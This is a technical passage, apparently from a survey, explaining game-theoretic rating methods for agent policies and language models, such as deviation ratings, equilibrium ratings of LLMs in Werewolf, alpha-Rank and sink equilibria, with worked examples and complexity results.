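Copies of policies cause another problem, because the most even distribution changes when the evaluator adds a copy. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris and colleagues avoid this by rating policies on the gains from disobeying:

r_i(π_i′) = Σ σ(π) · [J_i(π_i′, π_−i) − J_i(π)]

This rating is the change in agent i's average payoff if it ignores the mediator and always plays π_i′. It can't be above zero in an equilibrium. A rating near zero means the agent would lose little by always playing that policy.

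The calculation first finds the distribution that minimizes the largest of these gains across all agents and policies. It then fixes the ratings that can't go any lower and repeats the step for the rest. Each step is a linear program that fixes at least one rating, so there are at most as many steps as policies.

For Bach or Stravinsky, the first step produces the coin toss again. The first person gets 2.5 by obeying it. Always attending Bach would earn them 1.5, so its rating is −1, and always attending Stravinsky would earn them 1, so its rating is −1.5. For the second person, Bach is rated −1.5 and Stravinsky −1. Any distribution that favored one concert would raise one person's gain from disobeying above −1.

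Suppose the evaluator adds a copy of Bach for the first person. The mediator can divide the recommendations between the two copies in any way, but the gains from disobeying can take exactly the same values as before. Both copies therefore rate −1, and the other ratings do not change. The ratings are also *mixture invariant*, meaning that a policy that tosses a coin between Bach and Stravinsky would rate halfway between them, at −1.25.

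*Offset invariance* means that the ratings don't depend on anything an agent can't influence. Suppose the first person receives a bonus of 10 whenever the second attends Bach. The bonus is the same whatever the first person does, so the deviation ratings stay at −1 and −1.5. But the payoff rating of Bach rises from 3 to 13, while Stravinsky's stays at 2.

Deviation ratings always exist and are unique, and a policy that does at least as well as another in every situation never rates lower. In two-player zero-sum games, they equal the Nash averaging ratings up to a constant, but their clone invariance also holds in games that have more players or aren't zero-sum.

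Deviation ratings are unique because they rely on a particular way of selecting an equilibrium, and evaluators may want to select one differently. In the stag hunt, the procedure gives a distribution in which both hunters hunt stag two thirds of the time and both hunt hare the other third. Each hunter averages 11/3 by following the recommended actions and would get 3 by always hunting either animal, so stag and hare both rate −2/3. Under the same distribution, their payoff ratings are 4 for stag and 3 for hare. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting rates 0 and cooperating −1, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Deviation ratings measure individual incentives, so someone interested in joint gains needs to look at the payoffs too.

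Marris and colleagues also tested whether the ratings help improve a population of policies. They started with eight random policies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. Deviation ratings brought the population closer to equilibrium in both a zero-sum game and a general-sum game, while ordinary averages did so only in the zero-sum game. The test used only one game of each kind, so it is more a demonstration than a general result.

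The main difficulty is the size of the payoff table. The linear program has one variable for every joint policy, so the ten different warehouse robots would need nearly 10 million variables and measurements of as many policy combinations. Correlated equilibria can also be hard to find when there are too many policies to list. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and Daskalakis, 2026) proves that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete in polytope games, where constraints describe the available strategies. This hardness result doesn't affect a meta-game whose full payoff table fits in a computer's memory.

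### Rating language models against prompts

Liu and colleagues treat the evaluation of language models as a game between a "king", a "rebel" and a prompt player. The king and the rebel each choose a model, the prompt player chooses a prompt, and a judge compares the two models' answers. The king's payoff ranges from 1 for a clear win to −1 for a clear loss, and the rebel usually gets the negative of that. The prompt player's payoff is the size of the difference, so it is highest for prompts that separate the two models. If the rebel picks the same model as the king, it loses 1. Without this penalty, both could settle on the same model, and the prompt player would have no reason to prefer one prompt over another.

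As in a deviation rating, a model's rating is the change in the king's payoff from switching to that model, but the method selects an equilibrium differently. One version uses a coarse correlated equilibrium and the other uses a Nash equilibrium. To find the Nash equilibrium, the computer starts with players who choose almost at random and gradually makes them more sensitive to payoffs, following the equilibrium as it changes. Marris and colleagues report that this procedure leads to the randomized equilibrium in Bach or Stravinsky, so both concerts would rate 0.

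Copies can affect the starting point. With one policy A and three copies of B, the most even distribution gives each a quarter, so B gets 75% in total. Liu and colleagues replace ordinary entropy with *affinity entropy*, which takes account of how similar the policies' payoffs are. In its simplest setting, if policies are either identical or completely unlike, it equals

H = 1 − Σ_g (x_g)²

where x_g is the total probability of all copies in group g. The maximum is now at 50% for A and 50% for the three copies of B together. The guarantee covers only exact copies, but they found that near-copies changed the rankings only gradually.

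They also simulated what happens when developers try to maximize their ratings. Each simulated model had a list of skills, and each round added a new model with the highest possible rating. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialized in the skills that the initial prompts tested most, while under the equilibrium ratings they kept improving across different skills. The simulation treats skills as independent and improvements as random, so it illustrates an incentive but does not estimate how strongly real developers respond to it.

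Ignoring repetition isn't always desirable. If half of all users want help with spreadsheets, repeated spreadsheet prompts reflect real demand. Clone invariance also doesn't correct for a biased judge. In the comparison of 17 models, the judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also came first in the equilibrium ratings. Liu and colleagues warn that a judge may prefer its own answers. The comparison also took a lot of computation, because it required 544,000 judgments, eight for each of 136 pairs of models on each of 500 prompts.

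### Werewolf

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adapted this approach to rate eight language models on 31,472 games of Werewolf. Two players in the meta-game each choose a model, and a third chooses a role. If v(m, r) is model m's win rate in role r, the payoff from choosing model a against model b is

v(a, r) − v(b, r)

The other model player gets the opposite, and the role player gets the size of the difference. The meta-game averages over each model's teammates and opponents, so it has only 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 combinations, far fewer than the possible line-ups of eight models.

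The researchers chose the most even correlated equilibrium because a Nash equilibrium might put all its weight on a single role, making the ratings depend on noise in that role's results. They also softened the payoffs by replacing each difference in win rates with the probability that one model's win rate, drawn from a bell curve, would exceed the other's. As they describe it, the curve is as wide as the spread of a single game's outcomes, so win rates of 60% and 50% give a probability of about 56%, however many games were played.

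The table compares these ratings with Elo ratings fitted to how often each model did better than each other model in the same games. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Equilibrium rating (%) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36 (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) |
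| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.23 (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) |
| Grok 4 | −5.28 (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 (fixed) |

The order is the same. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also compared the equilibrium ratings with a version of Elo for groups and with OpenSkill, a rating system for team games. They again found consistent rankings, but report that the equilibrium ratings had narrower confidence intervals and separated the leading models better. This is partly due to the method, because the best model's rating is always close to zero and has little room to vary. At the lower end, the equilibrium ratings barely distinguish the two Grok models, while Elo puts them 11 points apart.

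In this experiment, the equilibrium method's main benefit was that it broke each rating down by role. Both Gemini models had positive contributions in every role, and GPT-5 mini had negative ones in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as the Seer, and the researchers suggest they may have struggled to share private information without arousing suspicion. Developers can use these results to decide what to improve, whereas a single Elo rating doesn't show where a model is weak.

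Role-specific ratings still don't show which models work well together. The researchers estimated how a team's win rate changes when one model replaces another, and found that substituting Gemini 3 Pro raised it in every role. They also tried to rank all 28 pairs of models as partners, counting a win for one pair when both its members won and both members of another pair lost. Even with more than 31,000 games, 48% of the possible pair comparisons had no data, and the results were too close to support a ranking.

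## Can policies be ranked by where evolution would take them?

Agents that adapt by trial and error may never reach a Nash equilibrium, so the α-Rank method of Omidshafiei and colleagues models how agents adapt. It assumes populations of agents that tend to copy whatever earns more, calculates how much time these populations spend on each joint policy, and ranks the joint policies by that time. The same calculation works for any number of players, whether or not their roles are equal.

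### Markov chains

A *Markov chain* models a system that moves at random between states, where the probabilities of the next move depend only on the current state. Suppose a warehouse robot is either working or charging. Each hour, a working robot goes to charge with probability 0.1, and a charging robot returns to work with probability 0.5. If w and c are the shares of time the robot spends working and charging in the long run, then 0.1 × w = 0.5 × c, because it must start charging as often as it stops. Since w + c = 1, the robot works five sixths of the time and charges one sixth.

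These long-run shares are the chain's *stationary distribution*. If the system can get from every state to every other, there is exactly one stationary distribution, and it doesn't depend on where the system started. In α-Rank the states are joint policies, and each joint policy's score is its share in the stationary distribution.

### From a payoff table to a ranking

The evaluator first needs the complete payoff table of the meta-game. Each player then gets a population of m imaginary individuals (50 in the paper's small examples) who all follow the same policy. In Bach or Stravinsky, the first player's population might be 50 people who all go to Bach.

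Now one individual in one population switches to another policy at random. This individual is the *mutant*. Pairs of individuals from its population then meet repeatedly, and one of them may copy the other. Let Δ be the mutant policy's payoff minus the resident policy's, given what the other populations are doing. When a resident considers copying a mutant, it does so with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−αΔ))

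The number α, called the *ranking intensity*, determines how much payoffs affect copying. If α is 0, residents and mutants copy each other 50% of the time, regardless of payoffs. If α is 0.1 and the mutant policy earns 2 more than the resident policy, a resident copies a mutant 55% of the time, and a mutant copies a resident 45% of the time.

The mutant policy eventually either spreads to the whole population or dies out. Omidshafiei and colleagues assume that mutations are so rare that this always happens before the next mutation in any population. Each population therefore contains at most two policies at a time, and once the mutant has spread or died out, a single joint policy describes the whole system until the next mutation.

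The chance that a lone mutant's policy takes over is its *fixation probability*, ρ. However many mutants there currently are, their number is e^(−αΔ) times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one. It follows that

ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−αΔ) + e^(−2αΔ) + … + e^(−(m−1)αΔ))

and adding up the series gives

ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

If Δ is 0, every term in the series is 1, so ρ = 1/m.

With 50 individuals, α = 0.1 and a payoff advantage of 2, the fixation probability is (1 − e^(−0.2)) / (1 − e^(−10)), or about 0.18. A neutral mutant has a probability of 0.02, and a mutant that earns 2 less has about 0.00001. The better policy fails to take over more than four times in five, because a lone mutant often vanishes before anyone copies it. But the better policy will get other chances, and the worse policy almost never takes over.

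The fixation probabilities go into a *transition matrix*, which lists the chance of moving from each joint policy to each other one. All possible mutations are equally likely. If player k has |S_k| policies, there are Σ_k (|S_k| − 1) possible mutations, and the chance of moving between two joint policies that differ in one player's policy is

C = ρ / Σ_k (|S_k| − 1)

Moves that change two players' policies at once have probability zero, and the remaining probability is the chance that the joint policy stays the same. The evaluator then computes the stationary distribution of this transition matrix and ranks the joint policies by the share of time the process spends at each in the long run.

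### Bach or Stravinsky

In Bach or Stravinsky each person has one alternative, so two mutations are possible and each occurs half the time. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, the formulas give these results.

| Where the two people go | First person's change in payoff from switching | Second person's change in payoff from switching | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to Bach | −3 | −2 | 49.999% |
| Both to Stravinsky | −2 | −3 | 49.999% |
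| First to Bach, second to Stravinsky | +2 | +2 | 0.003% |
| First to Stravinsky, second to Bach | +3 | +3 | 0.00002% |

The populations leave a shared concert about once in 200,000 mutations, but they leave a mismatch after about four to six mutations. Omidshafiei and colleagues use the same payoffs, with an opera and a movie instead of the concerts, and also find that the populations spend half the time at each of the two matching outcomes. One of their figure captions assigns half the time to a mismatch, but this is a misprint, since their text and score table both give the matching outcomes.

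The method handles this asymmetric game without special treatment. The game has three Nash equilibria, but the method produces a single ranking, which here is a tie.

### The response graph

When α is large, the ranking depends mainly on which switches benefit the player making them. The *response graph* shows these switches. It has one node for every joint policy, and an arrow from one node to another if a single player can make that switch without doing worse. The new policy doesn't have to be the player's best response. Researchers have often approximated adaptive play by a random walk on a graph like this, and *Preference graphs* (2025) traces the idea back to the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838.

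A population that follows the arrows may enter a group of joint policies that it can't leave. A *sink component* is a group in which the arrows lead from every joint policy to every other, directly or through intermediate steps, and no arrow leads out. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only sink component is mutual defection. Bach or Stravinsky has two, one for each shared concert. A sink component with only one member is a Nash equilibrium in deterministic policies, because any player who switched would do worse.

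A sink component can also contain a cycle. In a symmetric two-player game, α-Rank can use one population instead of two, so each state is a single policy. A mutant's chance of taking over depends on what it and a resident score when they play each other. Suppose the policies are KataGo, a professional, an amateur, and the adversary that beats KataGo but loses to both humans. The arrows run from losers to winners, so the adversary can replace KataGo, either human can replace the adversary, the professional or KataGo can replace the amateur, and KataGo can replace the professional. These arrows form a cycle through all four players, which puts them in the same sink component.

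If α is large, every mutant that beats the current policy takes over. Of the three mutants that can appear in each population, only one can displace KataGo, while two can displace the adversary. When the moves into and out of each state balance, the population consists of KataGo 40% of the time, the professional 30%, the adversary 20% and the amateur 10%. Nash averaging would give the first three the same score because its equilibrium uses all of them. α-Rank can therefore separate policies within a cycle, and most Go players would accept the order it gives here.

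A random walk confined to one sink component is a *Markov-Conley chain*, which Omidshafiei and colleagues propose as an alternative to the Nash equilibrium. It is partly named after the mathematician Charles Conley, who showed how to divide any dynamical system into states it keeps returning to and states it only passes through. In the walk, switches that raise a player's payoff are equally likely, and switches between equal payoffs are less likely. Omidshafiei and colleagues prove that α-Rank's chain turns into these walks as α goes to infinity, because profitable mutants then always take over and unprofitable ones never do.

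An infinite α would leave populations stuck in whichever sink component they reached first, so there could be several stationary distributions. α-Rank therefore uses a large but finite value. The evaluator starts with a small α and keeps multiplying it until the ranking stops changing. This needs care because the chance of leaving a sink component soon becomes too small for a computer to represent accurately alongside the other probabilities. In Bach or Stravinsky with α = 1, a mutant who loses 2 by switching has a fixation probability of about 2 × 10^(−43).

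### How α-Rank chooses between sink components

The rare escapes determine which sink component ranks first. In the stag hunt, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are sink components. A hunter who switches alone from stag to hare loses less payoff than one who switches alone from hare to stag, so stag hunting breaks down more often. With 50 individuals per population and α = 0.1, both hunt hare 99% of the time and both hunt stag 0.7%. Raising α increases the imbalance. α-Rank therefore selects hunting hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium, although both hunters would earn more by hunting stag together.

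Omidshafiei and colleagues say their rankings involve no equilibrium selection problem. The evaluator doesn't have to choose between equilibria, but the choice depends instead on the model of mutation and copying. Someone who wants to know what the hunters could achieve together would need a different rule.

The choice also depends on the units of each player's payoffs. In Bach or Stravinsky, the second person prefers Stravinsky. Multiplying their payoffs by ten changes nobody's preferences and leaves the response graph as it was, but with α = 0.1 it raises the share of time at Bach from 50% to about 99%. The second person now has so much to lose that their population practically never abandons a shared concert. The first person's population occasionally does, and it leaves Stravinsky more often than Bach because it loses only 2 by leaving Stravinsky but 3 by leaving Bach. The Markov-Conley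 chains don't depend on units, as Omidshafiei and colleagues point out, but the comparison between them does. An evaluator whose agents have separately designed reward functions should check whether rescaling those functions changes the ranking.

### Time spent is not the same as strength

The difference from a Nash equilibrium is clearest in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors. Rock wins 1 from scissors, paper wins 0.5 from rock, and scissors wins 0.1 from paper. At the Nash equilibrium, each player throws rock 1/16 of the time, paper 5/8 and scissors 5/16. With a large α, α-Rank gives each throw a score of 1/3.

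At smaller values of α, the size of an advantage still matters. Paper loses to scissors by so little that scissors rarely take over a paper population. With 50 individuals and α = 1, the population therefore spends 67% of its time on paper, 19% on rock and 14% on scissors. At α = 10 the shares are 37%, 32% and 32%. Once α is large enough for even the smallest advantage to guarantee a takeover, only the directions of the arrows matter, so an error in a measured payoff can have a large effect if it reverses an arrow.

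The equal thirds are not advice on how to play. Someone who threw each option a third of the time in the biased game would lose an average of 0.17 a round to an opponent who always threw rock. Omidshafiei and colleagues call the Nash equilibrium prescriptive and their own method descriptive. Their method reports which policies survive when populations keep adapting, and a policy can survive without being good for anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the populations spend nearly all their time on mutual defection, which gives each player 1 instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

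Policies that don't survive may still differ greatly in strength. In the earlier example, Ann narrowly beats both Bob and Cat, while Bob beats Cat easily. α-Rank correctly ranks Ann first, while Elo ranks Bob first. But the evolutionary process spends all its time on Ann, so Bob and Cat tie for last with scores of zero. To compare them, the evaluator could remove Ann and run the calculation again.

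Copies of a policy affect α-Rank, a sensitivity that Omidshafiei and colleagues criticize in Elo. If we add a second copy of scissors to rock-paper-scissors, two of the three possible mutants can displace paper, while only one can displace rock or either copy of scissors. With a large α, paper's share falls from a third to a fifth, rock gets two fifths, and the two copies of scissors split the rest. A pool with many near-identical snapshots from one training run could distort the ranking in the same way.

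### What the experiments found

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to payoff tables from six sets of trained or computed policies. For the symmetric games, they used one population, so the number of states equals the number of policies.

| Game | States | Ranked first | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (AlphaGo versions) | 7 | Full program | 100% |
| Chess (AlphaZero snapshots) | 56 | Last snapshot | 39% |
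| Simulated football, two a side | 10 | Agent C | 42% |
| Kuhn poker, three players | 64 | Policies 2, 3, 3 | 22% |
| Kuhn poker, four players | 256 | Policies 3, 3, 3, 2 | 8% |
| Leduc poker, two players | 9 | Policies 0, 0 | 100% |

The Go result agrees with an earlier analysis of the same seven programs, which plotted how populations of three programs at a time would evolve. Covering every combination of three would take 35 plots for the Go programs and 27,720 for the 56 chess snapshots. α-Rank replaces these plots with one calculation, although in Go it shows little more than which program wins, because the other six all score zero.

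In chess, snapshots with more training usually ranked higher, but not always. A snapshot from 93.9% of the way through training came second with 22%, ahead of one from 98.7% with 19%. A snapshot from 86.4% came fifth with 5%, ahead of several later ones. Omidshafiei and colleagues also computed the most even Nash equilibrium, which Nash averaging uses, at successive points in training. Both methods gave weight only to recent snapshots but ranked some of them differently. Under both, some older snapshots dropped out and later returned as new opponents appeared. This matters to developers who discard old versions as soon as a newer one beats them.

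The football agents formed many cycles. Six of the ten survived. The top three, with 42%, 17% and 16% of the time, were the three that the agents' developers had singled out as strongest. The fourth had 14%, so it was hardly distinguishable from the third.

Kuhn poker is a tiny card game in which each player gets one card and can bet one chip beyond the initial stake. Policy 0 plays at random. Policies 1 to 3 come from successive rounds of training, and each is an approximate best response to the other players' earlier policies. The joint policy in which everyone uses policy 3 ranked second with three players, with 14%, and fifth with four players, with 6%.

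These scores are for joint policies, so to rate one player's policy, an evaluator has to add up the shares of all the joint policies that contain it. In the three-player game, the 12 highest-ranked joint policies account for 84% of the time. Within them, the third player uses policy 3 for 74% of the time and policy 1 or 2 for the rest, while the first player uses policies 2 and 3 for 40% each. The last round of training therefore seems to have clearly improved the third player's policy but not the first player's.

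Leduc poker is a somewhat larger card game, and its policies came from three successive stages of training. The evolutionary process spent all its time at the joint policy that combined both players' earliest policies. An earlier analysis reached the same conclusion, but someone had to choose between equilibria by hand.

These experiments show that one procedure can handle very different games. They are weaker evidence that its rankings are right, because there is no agreed ranking to compare them with, except in cases as one-sided as AlphaGo's.

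### Is the method tractable?

Computing the stationary distribution takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of joint policies. It can be faster because most entries in the transition matrix are zero. With six players and four policies each, there are 4,096 joint policies, but a single mutation can lead from each one to only 18 others, so 99.5% of the entries are zero.

Yang and colleagues object that calling α-Rank tractable hides the hard part, because it takes as given a payoff table that is exponentially large. They draw an analogy with the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and for which no fast method is known. If someone supplied a list of every possible route with its length, finding the shortest would be easy, but making the list would take exponential time.

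Both sides are right, but about different quantities. Omidshafiei and colleagues compare α-Rank with finding a Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-complete even with the whole payoff table. α-Rank is easier given the same table, but the comparison doesn't help an evaluator who has only a list of policies and a simulator.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that finding the top-ranked joint policy from such a list is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. They reason that checking a proposed winner seems to require solving the whole problem, which takes exponential time with known methods. That doesn't establish NP-hardness, which requires showing that a fast method for finding the top-ranked joint policy would yield fast methods for all those other problems.

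Finding the top-ranked joint policy can be hard whether or not the conjecture is true. Suppose every joint policy gives everyone a payoff of 0 except one, which gives everyone 1. When α is large, that one ranks first. An evaluator who can learn payoffs only by running the simulator may have to try nearly every joint policy before finding it.

Yang and colleagues also estimate that just building the transition matrix for about 20 agents with eight policies each would cost a trillion dollars, but their own formula implies about $72,000. For N agents with k policies each, it counts 10 · k^N · N · (k − 1) operations, which here is 1.6 × 10^21. The graphics processor in their example performs up to 5.6 trillion operations a second and rents for $0.90 an hour. The cost does pass a trillion dollars at 28 agents, so correcting the error postpones the problem by only eight agents. Storing the matrix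 would be impossible well before that, since for 20 agents it would fill more than a billion terabytes.

They also estimate the cost of the payoff tables at $207 million for seven Go programs, $352,000 for the chess snapshots, $4,100 for the football agents, $420 for Leduc poker and less than a dollar for Kuhn poker. These figures appear to measure the cost of training the policies, not of playing them against one another. They include computation that neural networks need only for learning, and the chess estimate counts a single program although 56 snapshots make 1,540 pairings. An evaluator whose policies already exist doesn't have to pay for training them again. The Go figure also doesn't match the stated rental price, at which its 1.9 million days of processor time would cost about $41 million.

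For the ten different warehouse robots with five policies each, the obstacle is the 7.2 billion runs needed to measure the payoffs. The matrix itself is manageable, since its roughly 400 million nonzero entries would fit in a few gigabytes of memory.

### A solver that samples

Yang and colleagues' method, α^α-Rank, avoids storing the matrix. The stationary distribution stays the same after a step of the chain, so the method searches for the distribution that changes least. It starts with equal shares for all joint policies, then repeatedly picks one at random and adjusts the shares to reduce how much that policy's share would change after a step. On random matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this was about 1,000 times faster than a standard implementation of α-Rank and used half the memory.

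The list of shares still has one entry for every joint policy, so they add a second procedure that starts with only a few of each agent's policies. It finds the top-ranked joint policy among these, adds each agent's best response to it, and repeats until there is nothing new to add. If the initial selection is poor, the procedure can miss the joint policy that ranks highest overall, so they run it from several different selections. They have no proof that it always finds that joint policy.

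One test simulated five cars on a highway, each with a choice of five driving policies ranging from sensible to dangerous, giving 3,125 joint policies. The researchers designed it so that the right answer was five sensible drivers, and both versions of their method found it. The version that started with a few policies needed fewer steps, probably because it spent less time on dangerous drivers.

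The largest test used a model of magnetism from physics, with 25 spins on a five-by-five grid. Each spin can point up or down, which makes 2^25, or about 33 million, joint policies. The test treated each spin as an agent that earns more when it agrees with the others. The method produced the same change from order to disorder at rising temperatures as a standard physics simulation. It ran on a single computer with 64 gigabytes of memory.

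This result shows that the search can handle a very large set of joint policies when each payoff comes from a short formula, as a spin's does. It doesn't show that the search can do so when each payoff takes hundreds of runs to estimate, as a warehouse robot's does. The search also skips most of the 33 million joint policies, so it finds a winner but doesn't produce a full ranking.

### What later theory adds

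α-Rank's chain is a simplified version of the *replicator dynamic*, a standard model of evolution in very large populations. If x_i is the share of a population that follows policy i, f_i is that policy's payoff and f̄ is the population's average payoff, then x_i changes at the rate

x_i · (f_i − f̄)

A policy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. Unlike in α-Rank, the population can contain any mixture of policies, and that mixture can change chaotically.

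The places where such a system can end up are its *sink chain components*. Within one of these regions, the system can get from any point to any other with the help of tiny nudges, but small enough nudges can't take it out. Omidshafiei and colleagues prove that every sink chain component contains at least one Markov-Conley chain. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (Biggar and Shames, 2022) proved the conjecture that sink chain components always exist under the replicator dynamic.

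The match is closest in zero-sum games. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) proves that such a game has exactly one sink chain component, which is determined by the sink component of the response graph. If some equilibrium uses every policy, the sink chain component is the entire game, and we cannot use the response graph to rule out any policy, as happens in both versions of rock-paper-scissors.

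Outside zero-sum games, cycles can also attract the populations. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove that if a sink component consists of a single cycle, populations that start close enough to it will approach it, whatever the exact sizes of the payoffs. They also give a fast test of whether a given cycle is stable. In one of their examples, a game with three players and two policies each, the only Nash equilibrium is unstable and play settles into a cycle of six joint policies. Earlier work showed that payoffs on this cycle can be much higher than at the equilibrium, so an evaluator who looked only at the equilibrium could badly underestimate how well adapting agents would do.

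*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) proposes reporting where play ends up from a given start, instead of one ranking for all starts. In its Markov chain, the chance of each switch is proportional to how much the player gains by it, and a sink component is a set of joint policies that play never leaves once it enters. In the stag hunt, if one hunter starts with stag and the other with hare, the stag hunter would gain 2 by switching and the hare hunter would gain 1, so both end up hunting hare with probability 2/3 and stag with probability 1/3. If all four joint policies are equally likely at the start, the overall chances are 58% for hare and 42% for stag, compared with 99% and 0.7% under α-Rank.

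The gap comes from the time scale. Hakim and colleagues describe where play first settles, while α-Rank describes populations that have had time for extremely rare escapes. For agents that will train for a few weeks and then be deployed, Hakim and colleagues' forecast is probably more relevant, but making it requires knowing something about where training starts.

Hakim and colleagues also prove that a computer can find all the sink components in time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table. But some games have a much shorter description, for example because each agent's payoff depends on only a few neighbors. Given only that description, finding the sink components is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. This result is proven, and it concerns a problem closely related to the one in Yang and colleagues' conjecture.

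Researchers had conjectured that the sink components of the response graph correspond one to one to the regions where the replicator dynamic ends up. Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved this with a counterexample in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025), although the correspondence holds in certain classes of games. Hakim and colleagues also ask whether the time a random walk spends on each joint policy within a sink component matches the behavior of the replicator dynamic there. α-Rank's scores within a cycle, such as the 40% for KataGo and 20% for its adversary, depend on that random walk. The theory therefore gives some support to α-Rank's division of policies into those that survive and those that disappear, but less to its ranking of the survivors.

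## What changes if agents switch only to their best response?

In α-Rank, a population can switch to any policy that earns more than its current one. By contrast, when an agent trains by reinforcement learning while the others hold their policies fixed, it faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and its training algorithm usually looks for the best policy it can find. Yan and colleagues therefore allow only switches to a best response, and score joint policies by the payoffs agents collect as they continue to switch this way.

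### The strict best-response graph

Each joint policy is again a node. An arrow leads from one joint policy to another if only one agent's policy differs, the new policy is a best response to the others' policies, and the switch strictly raises that agent's payoff. In the warehouse with ten robots and five policies each, a joint policy can have up to 40 outgoing arrows in α-Rank's graph. In the best-response graph, it has at most ten, unless a robot has several equally good best responses.

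The two graphs can have different sinks. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the first player throws paper and the second throws rock. The second player could switch to paper for a draw or to scissors for a win. α-Rank's graph has an arrow for each switch, but the strict best-response graph has only the arrow to scissors. The first player then answers scissors with rock, the second answers rock with paper, and so on through the six joint policies in which somebody wins. These six form the sink component of the strict best-response graph, because play never moves from them to a draw. In α-Rank's graph, the sink component contains all nine joint policies.

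A sink component of the best-response graph is called a *sink equilibrium*. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta introduced the concept in 2005 while studying how much a system loses when its users act selfishly. The usual measure of that loss, the price of anarchy, compares the worst Nash equilibrium with the best outcome a planner could impose. Because selfish players may never reach a Nash equilibrium, the three researchers proposed a "price of sinking" that uses the worst sink equilibrium instead. For this measure, the value of a sink is the average total payoff over a long random walk inside it, as Hakim and colleagues explain.

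Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium. If we merge each group of joint policies that can all reach one another into a single point, the arrows between the merged points cannot form a loop, because the points on a loop could all reach one another and would already have been merged. Following the arrows therefore never leads back to the same point, and since there are finitely many points, it must eventually lead to one with no arrows out, which is a sink.

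As in α-Rank's graph, a sink with one member is a Nash equilibrium in deterministic policies, also called a pure Nash equilibrium. Here, every pure Nash equilibrium is also a sink with one member, because no agent can gain by switching.

### Two ways to score a sink

A game can have several sinks, so Yan and colleagues need a way to compare them. They first define the performance of a joint policy s as a weighted average of the agents' payoffs:

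W(s) = Σ_i w_i · J_i(s)

The weights w_i add up to 1. Equal weights measure how well the agents do on average, and putting all the weight on one agent measures how well that agent does.

The *cycle-based metric* of a sink is the lowest average performance over any cycle of arrows inside it:

M_c = min over cycles C of (1/|C|) · Σ_{s in C} W(s)

A pure Nash equilibrium counts as a cycle of length one. The metric uses the worst cycle because agents take turns at random and may end up in any cycle, so the score is a lower bound on their long-run average. Every joint policy in a sink gets that sink's score, and joint policies outside all sinks get zero. Zero is the lowest possible score only if payoffs cannot be negative, so an evaluator may first have to add a constant to them.

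In the stag hunt, with equal weights, both hunting stag scores 4, both hunting hare scores 3, and the two mismatches score 0. Stag therefore ranks higher under the metric, while α-Rank's Markov chain spends 99% of its time on hare. But the metric gives no credit to a good outcome that agents would abandon. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection scores 1 and mutual cooperation scores 0, although each agent's payoff from mutual cooperation is 3. Like any weighted sum, the metric also depends on the units of each agent's payoffs.

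Adding a copy of a policy does not change the scores, because a cycle through the copy has the same payoffs as the original cycle. But it can change the number of sinks. If the copied policy is used in a pure Nash equilibrium, the game then has two one-member sinks with equal scores, because neither joint policy has an arrow to the other.

The *memory-based metric* is for a training system that can store only the last m joint policies. It is the lowest average performance over any path of m joint policies inside the sink. If m is small, this score can differ a lot from the cycle-based one. Suppose a sink is a single cycle of four joint policies with performances 0, 0, 1 and 1. Its cycle-based score is 0.5, while its memory-based score is 0 if m is 2, 0.5 if m is 4, and 1/3 if m is 6, because the worst path of six covers the two zeros twice. With m equal to 2, a sink with a steady performance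 of 0.3 would score higher than this cycle.

### A cycle that both agents would do better to leave

Yan and colleagues give an example of a sink with four joint policies, in which two agents each have two policies. The first agent scores 1 if the policies match and 0 if they differ, and the second scores 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Whichever agent scores 0 switches policies and then scores 1, which leaves the other with 0. One agent always scores 1 and the other 0, so with equal weights every joint policy has a performance of 1/2, and the sink scores 1/2 on both metrics.

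Suppose each agent also has a third, safe policy that gives it a reward of 0.75 whichever of the first two policies the other agent is using. Neither agent ever switches to it, because whenever an agent's reward is 0, switching to the other of its first two policies gives it 1. Each agent therefore averages 0.5 when it could have had 0.75.

This is why a sink need not match any coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by ignoring the mediator and always playing one fixed policy. A mediator who recommended only the four joint policies in the cycle would have to give each agent at least 0.75 on average, or 1.5 in total, but the two agents' payoffs in the cycle always add up to 1. The same argument works whenever the safe policy pays more than 0.5. Yan and colleagues also give a game with a coarse correlated equilibrium that lies partly outside every sink, so an algorithm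 for finding one kind of equilibrium cannot simply be reused to find the other.

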